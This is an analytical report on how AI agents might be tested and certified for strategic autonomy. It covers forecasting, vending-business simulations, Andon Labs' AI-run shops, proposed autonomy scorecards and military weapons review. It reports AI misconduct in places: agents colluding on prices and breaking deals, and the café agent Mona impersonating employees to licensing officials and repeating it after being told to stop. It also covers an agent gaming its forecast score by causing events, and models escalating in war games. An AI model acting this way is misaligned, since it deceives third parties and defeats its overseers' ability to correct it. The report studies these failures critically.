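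Randomised trials solve this problem for decisions that a city can repeat. The agent could predict how much a discount would encourage farms to meet a water-saving target, and the city could offer the discount to farms chosen at random. If the discount cut the share missing the target from 20 to 10 per cent, a trial with about 400 farms would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Accurate predictions across a series of such trials would be good evidence that the agent understands how farmers respond to prices. A city cannot test ten-year contracts this way, by signing 200 and declining another 200, so for its largest commitments it would still have to rely on the agent's skill at smaller ones.

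### Forecasts that change the outcome

According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that economic forecasting faced a fundamental obstacle because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. For example, a warning of heavy traffic can send drivers elsewhere and leave the road clear. Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in 2020. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention that changes the outcome.

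Herbert Simon and two other scholars answered Morgenstern by arguing that a forecaster can take the reaction to a forecast into account. Suppose the chance of a water shortage is 60 per cent if the agent announces no risk, and residents save enough water to reduce the true risk by five points for every ten points of risk announced. Announcing 60 per cent would lower the risk to 30 per cent and make the forecast wrong, but announcing 40 per cent would lower it to 40 per cent and make the forecast accurate. If the announced probability is p and the true one is f(p), a forecast is accurate when f(p) = p. Such a value of p exists as long as f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause jumps in the true probability.

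Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that an efficient method can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect them. But he also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the shortage example, announcing a 100 per cent risk would reduce the true risk to 10 per cent. That is the best announcement for avoiding a shortage, at least until residents stop believing the warnings, but its expected Brier score is 0.9. This is worse than the 0.24 for the accurate forecast, which leaves the city with a 40 per cent risk.

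An agent with strategic authority could improve its forecasting score by causing the events it predicts. If the city judged the agent by its Brier score, the agent could predict that the northern farms would run short of water and then allocate their water elsewhere. An examiner should therefore score the agent's forecasts only on events it can't influence much, and judge its decisions by their results for the city.

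A forecaster can also learn how people react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which developers train a model, deploy it, observe how the world has changed and retrain it. This could work for monthly water prices, but strategic decisions are too rare for many rounds, so the remaining option is to simulate the people who would react.

### A simulated vending business

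Simulations let an agent act and then deal with the results of its actions, as war games do for military decisions. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built one around a vending machine. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent can look up products, email people, and check its stock and money. A second agent carries out the tasks that would be physical in the real world.

Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones for a long time. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, according to a summary by Steel.dev. Every model also had runs that failed because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was, so more memory might not have prevented them.

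Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the average final balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, and Epoch AI says even the top models make a small fraction of that. This estimate is a weaker basis for comparison than results from people who had played the same game.

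Five runs are also too few to establish reliability. Even if none fails, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is 45 per cent. Averaging the results can also hide a failure. Four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing have the same average as five that each end with $8,000, but a city would much prefer the second record.

A version with competing agents comes closer to testing how a system handles neighbours who react to it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

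The score counts money from price-fixing like any other money. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson has said more ruthless models were more profitable in tests. A city that chose its water agent by how much money the agent saved might therefore select one that treated the farms badly. The simulation also gives every agent its goal, so it tests how well an agent pursues profit for a year but not how well it judges whether the business should pursue profit.

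### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic then moved the experiment into Anthropic's office, where a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop. Claudius gave too many discounts and free items, so they added an AI chief executive called Seymour. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The shop began to make money, perhaps "in spite of the CEO", as Anthropic put it. There was no second shop without a chief executive for comparison, so nobody could tell whether Seymour had helped. By August 2025, Andon's agents were running seven real vending machines, with total sales of just over $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

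An agent has much more authority at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company card and the shop, which has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours, interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off, and hired staff.

The store has not made a profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). Sales were about $20,000, and running the AI model cost about the same, according to etailment. Those figures imply that about $59,000 left the account, of which $57,500 would have gone on the model and five months' rent. That leaves about $1,300 for stock, furniture and wages. Unless the reported figures are badly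 off, someone else must have paid some of the bills, and the store's true loss is larger than the fall in its balance.

Some of Luna's decisions look poor by any standard. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop. It also let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning.

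The best-documented decision is the dismissal of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Months later, Andon's staff told Luna to search its memory for its policies and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The staff did the strategic part by noticing that there was a question to ask, and the answer was fairly obvious once they had asked it.

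Andon's staff approve significant purchases, as Moneywise reports, and they have stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law. Petersson nonetheless describes Andon's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists "strategic uncertainties" among the things Luna takes to its human board. If that account is accurate, people are still helping with the decisions that a test of strategic autonomy would need Luna to make alone. This oversight is a sensible way to protect employees, but it makes the store's results the joint work of Luna and its supervisors.

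An agent may also ignore its supervisors. At Andon's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona wrote to alcohol licensing officials under the names of Andon employees. After being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026), but its failure to follow the instruction matters more to a body that wants to keep the power to correct an agent.

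One run is enough to prove that a failure can happen, so these trials are useful evidence against giving such agents full control, though they are poor evidence of how often the failures happen. Luna ran on at least two different models during the experiment, so its one run did not test a single system. New shops also often lose money under human managers, and Andon had no human-run shop with the same budget for comparison. A profit would not have proved much either, because after one success in one trial, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is 95 per cent.

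Andon has begun repeating parts of its runs to learn more from each one. It replayed the dismissal on seven leading models and said most would have made the same decision. Petersson has also described turning the operating histories of real shops into repeatable tests (AI Engineer, 2026). An examiner could give a hundred agents the same attendance records, with no hint that anything was wrong, and count how many raised the problem by the fifth late shift. The records could not show, however, whether an early warning would have made the employee punctual.

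## Proposed scorecards and certificates for AI agents

Forecasting tests and business trials produce scores, but someone still has to decide what score should earn an agent more authority. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 offer rules for this, but they mostly set their numbers without deriving them.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do. For the water agent, the levels would look like this:

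| Level | User's role | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and decide, with the agent's help when they want it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and take over any task at will |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Respond when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Read the logs and, in an emergency, switch the agent off |

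These levels describe how much people take part after making a request, but not how much the request leaves the agent to decide. A Level 5 agent with a precise goal has no strategic autonomy, but a Level 4 agent may have some if its goal is vague, because it may not recognise which choices need approval.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument modelled on a safety case, to an outside body. The body would run private tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with its current model, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to show that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. A Level 3 certificate would therefore be evidence that the water agent consults the engineers, but not that it makes good enough decisions to stop consulting them.

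Feng and colleagues also propose a test of how much help an agent needs. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until its success rate reaches a threshold T. They do not specify T, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the water agent succeeds on 82 per cent of tasks alone, 91 per cent with approvals and 97 per cent with advice. It is a Level 5 agent if T is 80 per cent, Level 4 if T is 90 per cent and Level 3 if T is 95 per cent. The test also measures something different from the certificate. An agent that could manage alone but always consults would reach Level 5 on the test and could still hold a Level 3 certificate.

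### A certificate with pass marks

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate with numerical pass marks for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. Software turns the rules that apply to an agent into test scenarios, and a language model judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of scenarios gets approval. One that passes between 80 and 95 per cent needs human review before deployment, and the system blocks any agent that scores lower. Tuan and Sanyal also state, as an axiom they did not test, that the pass mark should rise with the agent's autonomy.

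They report running an agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If the two misses were separate cases, its pass rate was 93 per cent. The tests exposed the faulty rule, but the pass mark alone would only have sent the agent to a person for review.

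A certificate also requires scenarios that cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable rules. In the main pilot, Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of generating scenarios against 125 legal requirements, and the best covered 48.3 per cent on average. Each set had only 30 scenarios for 25 requirements, so larger sets would probably cover more. But a scenario can cover a rule without catching a violation of it. When the researchers planted 25 faults in agents, the scenarios from the four methods caught 40 to 57 per cent of them.

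### Promotion and demotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose promoting an agent gradually, one skill at a time. Both work for Pheo, an AI company. The agent begins by observing, then writes drafts in isolation, then prepares outputs for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It needs only a person's authorisation to start drafting. Later promotions depend on its correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs in a window of N consecutive outputs that a person had to correct:

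promote if ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), and ρ(now) ≤ τ, and the quality scorer agrees, and a person has authorised it

Here τ is the highest acceptable correction rate. The quality condition is met if a large enough share of outputs reach a minimum score from the quality scorer, but it does not apply if no validated scorer exists. The system records the authorisation, so an auditor can find out who gave it.

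The agent is demoted automatically when ρ rises above a set limit or when it is too uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. To regain its level, it must meet every condition again and receive a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because a needless demotion wastes some of the engineers' time, while a late one could leave a field flooded. But demotion cannot release the city from contracts the agent has already signed.

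Under the requirement to improve, an agent that nobody ever has to correct can never earn promotion, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An agent with a steady correction rate of 1 per cent, measured over windows of 100 outputs, would meet the requirement only about a third of the time, by chance. Weber and Taneja could fix this by waiving the requirement for agents that stay below τ.

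A low correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend occasionally planting known errors. If reviewers catch 15 of 30 planted errors, a correction rate of 1 per cent implies a true error rate of about 2 per cent. The problem is worse once the agent acts alone, because people then intervene only in exceptional cases and record few corrections however badly it performs.

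For strategic decisions, even a window of five outputs takes a year to fill, so the first comparison would come after four years. That comparison would also be very noisy. If the agent's correction rate stayed at 10 per cent and τ were below 20 per cent, the agent would still have about a one in four chance of passing. Weber and Taneja's pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, compared ways of improving output quality and did not test promotion.

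### Gates on breadth and stability

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes thresholds for systems that may be generally intelligent. Its "homeostatic" account defines intelligence as a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together under stress. Breadth is a weighted average of scores on abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed. Stability combines three indices, which measure whether the system's pattern of strengths survives changed conditions, whether it retains what it learns for up to a week, and whether it makes fewer errors over repeated attempts.

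| What the system triggers | Breadth above | Stability above | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced monitoring | 60% | 0.75 | None |
| Safety review | 75% | 0.85 | Retention above 0.7 after 72 hours |
| General-purpose designation | 90% | 0.90 | Each index above a level calibrated on people |

These are danger thresholds, because a system that meets them gets more oversight and no extra authority. Requiring both breadth and stability is a poor way to decide which systems need that oversight. A system with a breadth of 95 per cent and a stability of 0.70 would not trigger even enhanced monitoring, though a capable but erratic system may need it more than most. A developer could also avoid a safety review by leaving a model unstable.

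The two gates would make more sense for qualification, where an agent should have both qualities, but the stability measure can miss a fall in scores. The index for the pattern of strengths uses correlation, so a system still gets a perfect mark if all its scores halve under stress. Reynolds recommends also reporting the fall in scores, but the gates do not include it.

### Thresholds by level

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) grades systems from fixed automation at Level 0 to full artificial general intelligence at Level 4. An agent must reach a minimum score, between 0 and 1, on each of nine axes, and a tenth axis for robots is optional.

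| Axis | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (actions without interruption) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning depth | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tool use | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision | above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coordination with other agents | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| World model (accuracy of forecasts) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
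| Output for its cost | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A Level 2 agent must also keep 80 per cent of its overall score for seven days, without human repairs, while testers change the software around it.

A score's meaning depends on where the evaluators put 0 and 1. The world-model axis compares an agent's Brier score with that of a reference forecaster. The superforecasters' score of 0.081 on ForecastBench is 68 per cent better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. Superforecasters therefore get 0.68 and miss the Level 3 threshold if 1 means perfection, but they get 1 if it means expert performance, which Chojecki gives as one possible anchor.

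Some of the axes would be strange requirements for a city to set. The autonomy axis counts uninterrupted actions, so an agent scores lower if it stops to ask about a risky contract. A Level 3 agent must also be good at modifying itself. But Feng and colleagues' certificates lapse when the agent's specifications change, and Tuan and Sanyal tie theirs to one exact version, so an agent that often revised itself would keep losing its certificate.

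### Where the numbers come from

| Number | Basis |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: success threshold T | Left open |
| Tuan and Sanyal: pass marks of 95 and 80%, rule coverage of 95% | Authors' choice |
| Weber and Taneja: comparison with three windows earlier | Authors' choice, to allow for normal variation |
| Weber and Taneja: limits for promotion and demotion | Left open |
| Reynolds: weights on abilities | Data from human intelligence tests, applied to AI by analogy, and the author's estimates |
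| Reynolds: gates on breadth and stability | Author's choice; "templates, not final cutoffs" |
| Chojecki: minimum scores and weights | Author's choice; "defaults" |

None of these numbers comes from a cost calculation, and the only data behind them are about people. Reynolds wants regulators to set the gates once they know how scores are distributed across many AI systems. That distribution would show which systems are unusual, but a system could score higher than 90% of the others and still be unfit to run a reservoir.

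The cost rule could fill at least one of the gaps by setting τ at the tolerable error rate, which is 1 per cent for the water agent's releases. The city would still have to plant errors to check that its reviewers were paying attention.

### Testing a threshold by changing it

An examiner can test how much the chosen weights and cut-offs matter by varying them. If every reasonable set gives the same verdicts, people don't have to agree on the exact values. Otherwise, someone should justify the values chosen, because the verdicts depend on them.

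In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) test the threshold for a score of how much control people have over a cyber weapon. The score is a weighted average of five dimensions, including the ability to override the weapon, and the main threshold is 0.875. They call their weights and threshold parameters "illustrative, not fitted". When they changed the weight on override from 0.15 to 0.45, the threshold moved only between 0.86 and 0.89. When they varied another input to the formula tenfold, it moved between 0.835 and 0.889.

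Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations, and all fell below the threshold, with the best scoring 0.66. A hypothetical well-governed system passed with 0.91, but lowering its scores by 0.05 on every dimension made it fail. The passing verdict was therefore less robust than the failing ones. They warn that a system built to sit just above a threshold "will sit just below it under a different hand". A city should therefore require a margin above the threshold at least as large as the difference between two competent examiners' scores.

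Reynolds's breadth score includes a similar check, which varies how closely the weights follow the human data. In an invented example, the score ranges from 71 to 76 per cent. The threshold for a safety review is 75 per cent, so the choice of weights could determine whether the system is reviewed.

A verdict that stays the same under these changes can still be wrong if the examiner left out an important dimension or tried only weights that share the same mistake.

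### What an average can hide

Suppose the city scores agents on forecasting, routine releases, stability and drought management, and passes any agent whose average is at least 0.80. An agent with 0.45 on drought management and 0.95 on everything else averages 0.825 and passes. One with 0.79 on all four fails, though it would be much safer in a drought. The first agent would fail only if drought management had more than 30 per cent of the weight.

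Nayak and colleagues point out the same flaw in their own score. A system with perfect marks on four dimensions and 0.60 on override would score 0.88 and clear the threshold, despite falling far short on override. Tuan and Sanyal's pass rate has this flaw too. Their certificate lists safety properties that an agent must never violate, but an agent that failed every test of one such property would still be approved if those tests made up less than 5 per cent of the total.

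Reynolds and Chojecki both use geometric means, which penalise a weak score more heavily than an ordinary average does. With stability indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.55. The penalty shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. On Chojecki's ten axes, an agent with a world-model score of 0.1 and perfect scores elsewhere would have an overall index of 0.79. The index falls to zero only if a score is exactly zero, so it is mainly the minimum score required on each axis that rules out an agent with one serious weakness.

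Each added minimum score fails more good agents, as with the city's three tests. If nine independent minimums each passed 90 per cent of good agents, only 39 per cent would pass all nine. Minimums also exclude agents for weaknesses that may not matter. A city with a single water agent has little reason to reject it for coordinating badly with other agents. Minimums make sense only where strength elsewhere cannot make up for a failure, as with drought management. The other scores should be allowed to offset one another.

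### Starting from the action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets the maximum autonomy for each type of action instead of giving the agent an overall grade. The framework is for software security, and it asks how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether there is time for a competent person to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. Applied to the water agent, it would give roughly these limits:

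| Action | Why | Maximum autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sort sensor alarms | Harmless, reversible and easy to check | Agent acts alone |
| Adjust a pump during the night | Reversible, with no time for review | Agent acts within limits set in advance |
| Change releases for the season | Serious, with time for review and a simulator to check against | Person approves each change |
| Sign a ten-year contract | Serious and hard to check | Agent advises and a person decides |
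| Change what the reserves are for | Alters the goal itself | Always a person |

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". It could make it much easier to qualify an agent for some strategic decisions. If a review costs $200,000 and the possible loss is $20 million, the city would need sixty years to test its agent. Suppose the city negotiates the right to leave any contract after a year for $1 million. If it leaves every bad one, the tolerable error rate rises from 1 to 20 per cent, and 14 good contracts in a row would be enough to show that the agent meets it. At five contracts a year, that takes about three years, plus a year to see how the last ones turn out. The city would have to pay for the exit clause and recognise a bad contract within the year.

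An independent check is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem measures this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted separately. If a checker misses 40 per cent of the water agent's errors but only 10 per cent of planted ones, the ratio is 4. If the agent errs in 2 per cent of its decisions, the checker would then miss errors in 0.8 per cent of all decisions, rather than the 0.2 per cent that the planted errors alone would suggest. Using several AI models helps, but in an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues that Ghanem cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

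Human reviewers can also lose their independence, so Ghanem wants them to form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. In Weber and Taneja's system, by contrast, the reviewer starts from the agent's best answer. An engineer may therefore accept a release they would not have proposed.

Too much review also causes problems. If people have to approve too many routine actions, they stop reading them, and Ghanem argues that checking a sample would catch more errors. But taking people off routine work leaves them out of practice when the agent needs help, so Ghanem wants organisations to schedule time for them to practise without the agent. Higher autonomy is justified when delay is harmful or when nobody could review an action in time.

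The framework is less clear about urgent, irreversible actions. One part allows an agent to act within preset limits only if its actions are reversible. The rule for assigning levels also allows this if an independent check exists and there is no time for review. These two provisions would conflict if, during a flood, the agent had ten minutes to release water that the city could never recover. Ghanem also leaves an accountable person to decide what counts as "low" or "high" on each criterion, so the city would have to choose its own cut-offs.

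Under this framework, only humans can decide to change the goal or the agent's preset limits, so the water agent could never gain full strategic autonomy, however good its record. It could come close if the city kept widening its limits. An agent that may sign any contract below $1 million can use twenty such contracts to commit the city to a strategy that nobody approved as a whole. The limits would therefore have to cap the agent's total commitments as well as the size of each contract.

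## Military command: review without a fixed number

Under American policy, senior officials review new types of autonomous weapon and decide whether the evidence is good enough. The policy sets no score that a weapon must reach before troops may use it. The rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

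### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Whoever commands or operates a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force, but a person does not have to approve each shot. The 2012 edition used the same words. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that that edition neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop".

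The appropriate degree of control depends on the weapon. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, so its crew might only switch on the defences and watch them. A commander choosing tomorrow's targets has time to examine each one. A flexible standard is useful when weapons differ this much, but it also lets the department describe almost any degree of control as appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase without clarifying it.

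Three officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before it goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A large enough change to the weapon's algorithms, its intended targets or the surroundings in which it will be used requires both approvals again.

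This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal systems such as jammers used against equipment, or supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The department exempts these systems because their tasks are narrow, and no exemption depends on a test score. SAE International's lower levels of driving automation similarly limit a car to certain roads.

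Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for more instructions. The armed services must also watch for changes that require new tests. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it contains no figures.

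A single acceptable error rate for all weapons would make little sense. A weapon might misidentify one vehicle in a hundred during tests, but if the enemy discovers which camouflage causes the mistake and paints every vehicle with it, the weapon may misidentify them all. Aviation's failure rates do not have this problem because bad weather does not adapt to exploit an aircraft's weaknesses. The harm from a mistake also varies, since a stray shot over open sea is less dangerous than one beside an airport.

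But without a fixed number, nobody outside the review can tell whether the officials held two weapons to the same standard, or whether they lowered it in a year when the armed forces were short of weapons. The reviewers could avoid much of this problem by writing down a threshold for each weapon and mission before testing starts, even if it stayed secret.

The directive also leaves out most strategic work. It covers only weapon systems, not cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, so software that plans a campaign for a general's staff needs no senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs force, because such software increasingly determines what drones strike. The extended definition would still cover only software that selects and engages targets without an operator, so it would probably exclude a planner that offers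 a general three campaigns, even though the planner has already ruled out all the others.

### Faster approval in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and then a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new edition, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and again gives no rate. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

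NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo instructing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers will issue temporary permission when testing points to low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Counting delay is sound in principle, since a base without defences is in danger while it waits. Under the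 cost rule, delay adds to the cost of review. But if a refusal takes more paperwork than an approval, officials have a reason to approve weapons they have doubts about.

The department also wants performance to decide which autonomous systems it buys in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the leaders of the department's new programme, Project Agincourt, as promising that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine the choice. Combat is the most realistic test available, but it reveals a dangerous fault only after the fault has caused harm. A Senate bill described in National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* would go further and create a command for autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, so the command that wanted the weapons would also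 judge them.

There are already signs that oversight is weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But a review without a pass mark depends heavily on the people who carry it out, and the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

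International rules seem unlikely to supply a standard. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports, citing the Washington Post, that the two countries got the requirements for weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft UN text.

### Testing an agent that helps to command

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing tests could support that promise. It collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, draws on interviews with a dozen experts, and identifies what each practice assumes about the system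 under test.

| Assumption | Why a test needs it | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can specify the system's behaviour | A sample of cases can then stand for the rest | It chooses its own sources, tools and steps, and may gain new tools after the test |
| The system stays stable | Old results still describe it | It remembers earlier sessions and may change its priorities |
| Tested parts make a tested whole | Engineers can check each part separately | Agents pass work to one another in ordinary language, and sound outputs can conflict |
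| People can supervise it | An operator can catch its mistakes | Operators lose track of how it works and have less time to step in |

One of their scenarios comes close to strategy. A commander gives an agent the objective of a campaign, and the agent produces possible courses of action over a long planning cycle. It assigns supply, strikes and intelligence gathering to three other agents and combines their answers. It stores its earlier plans and shifts its priorities when the enemy moves or the weather changes, without waiting for instructions.

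If the supply agent plans to bring fuel through a port that the strike agent plans to bomb, each could pass its own test and the combined plan would still fail. Repeating the whole exercise doesn't easily solve this, because small differences and errors build up over a long chain of steps, and the agent may produce a different plan each time.

Supervision may not catch the problem either. If all three options rest on the same wrong guess about the enemy's reserves, the commander can choose only among bad options. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent gains decision rights merely by selecting which sources to consult, because its selection determines what the commander can reason about. An army could therefore hand part of a strategic decision to an agent even while a general still signs every order.

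The weakest part of a safety case for such a system is the argument that connects the test results to the system's behaviour in the field. More tests of the same kind would not strengthen that argument. Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods cannot support a broad claim that the system is safe, but might support narrower claims as they mature.

They propose limiting the agent to a defined set of missions and judging both its final answer and how it got there, including the sources and tools it used. That would expose a planner that reached a sensible plan by misreading a report. Software could enforce some limits while the agent runs, and repeated trials could measure how much its behaviour varies. After deployment, monitors would look for drift in its goals and remeasure its normal behaviour. Each piece of evidence would expire under set conditions, and somebody would be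 responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

Expiry is the most useful of these ideas for strategic autonomy, because the responsible body has to keep deciding whether to renew permission. Limits on missions and actions help less. Software can stop a planner from assigning aircraft it doesn't control, but it can't detect that a campaign will lose the war despite winning every battle. Narrowing the mission makes the agent easier to test but leaves it fewer strategic decisions to make.

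Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, not by testing an agent. Secret programmes may have better methods than the published ones. The researchers also left out how to test human supervision, which depends on experiments with operators.

### Assessing capabilities one by one

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes examining each autonomous capability separately instead of asking whether a whole weapon is autonomous. One drone may navigate around obstacles, which is usually uncontroversial, and also use facial recognition to pick human targets, which is not. A public database would list each capability's uses, programming techniques and known risks. Developers would also record 11 categories of information for each capability in their own system,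 covering its components and the risks at every stage from design to deployment.

In their example, facial recognition could identify friendly soldiers or trigger a weapon. If it triggers a weapon, testers would have to ask whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise would fool it. The record would also identify the people responsible at each stage, so that investigators could trace a mistaken attack to a poor choice of training data as well as to the soldier who launched the drone.

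This approach applies to military systems that are not weapons, so it would cover the planning software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. However, it sets no thresholds, and capabilities that pass tests separately may still produce faults when several operate together. A system with ten capabilities has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Conn and colleagues ask developers to record how capabilities affect one another. An examiner could use these records to decide where to look, but someone would still have to test the complete system.

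### War games with language models

War games let evaluators watch complete systems make strategic decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same language model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Ten runs are too few to rule out rare behaviour. If a model never used nuclear weapons in ten games, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its rate of nuclear use would still be 26 per cent.

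*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. The researchers had 214 national-security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave language models the same decisions. The models and the experts agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive. Choices also differed between models, and depended on whether the model first simulated a team discussion. The simulated team members agreed far too readily.

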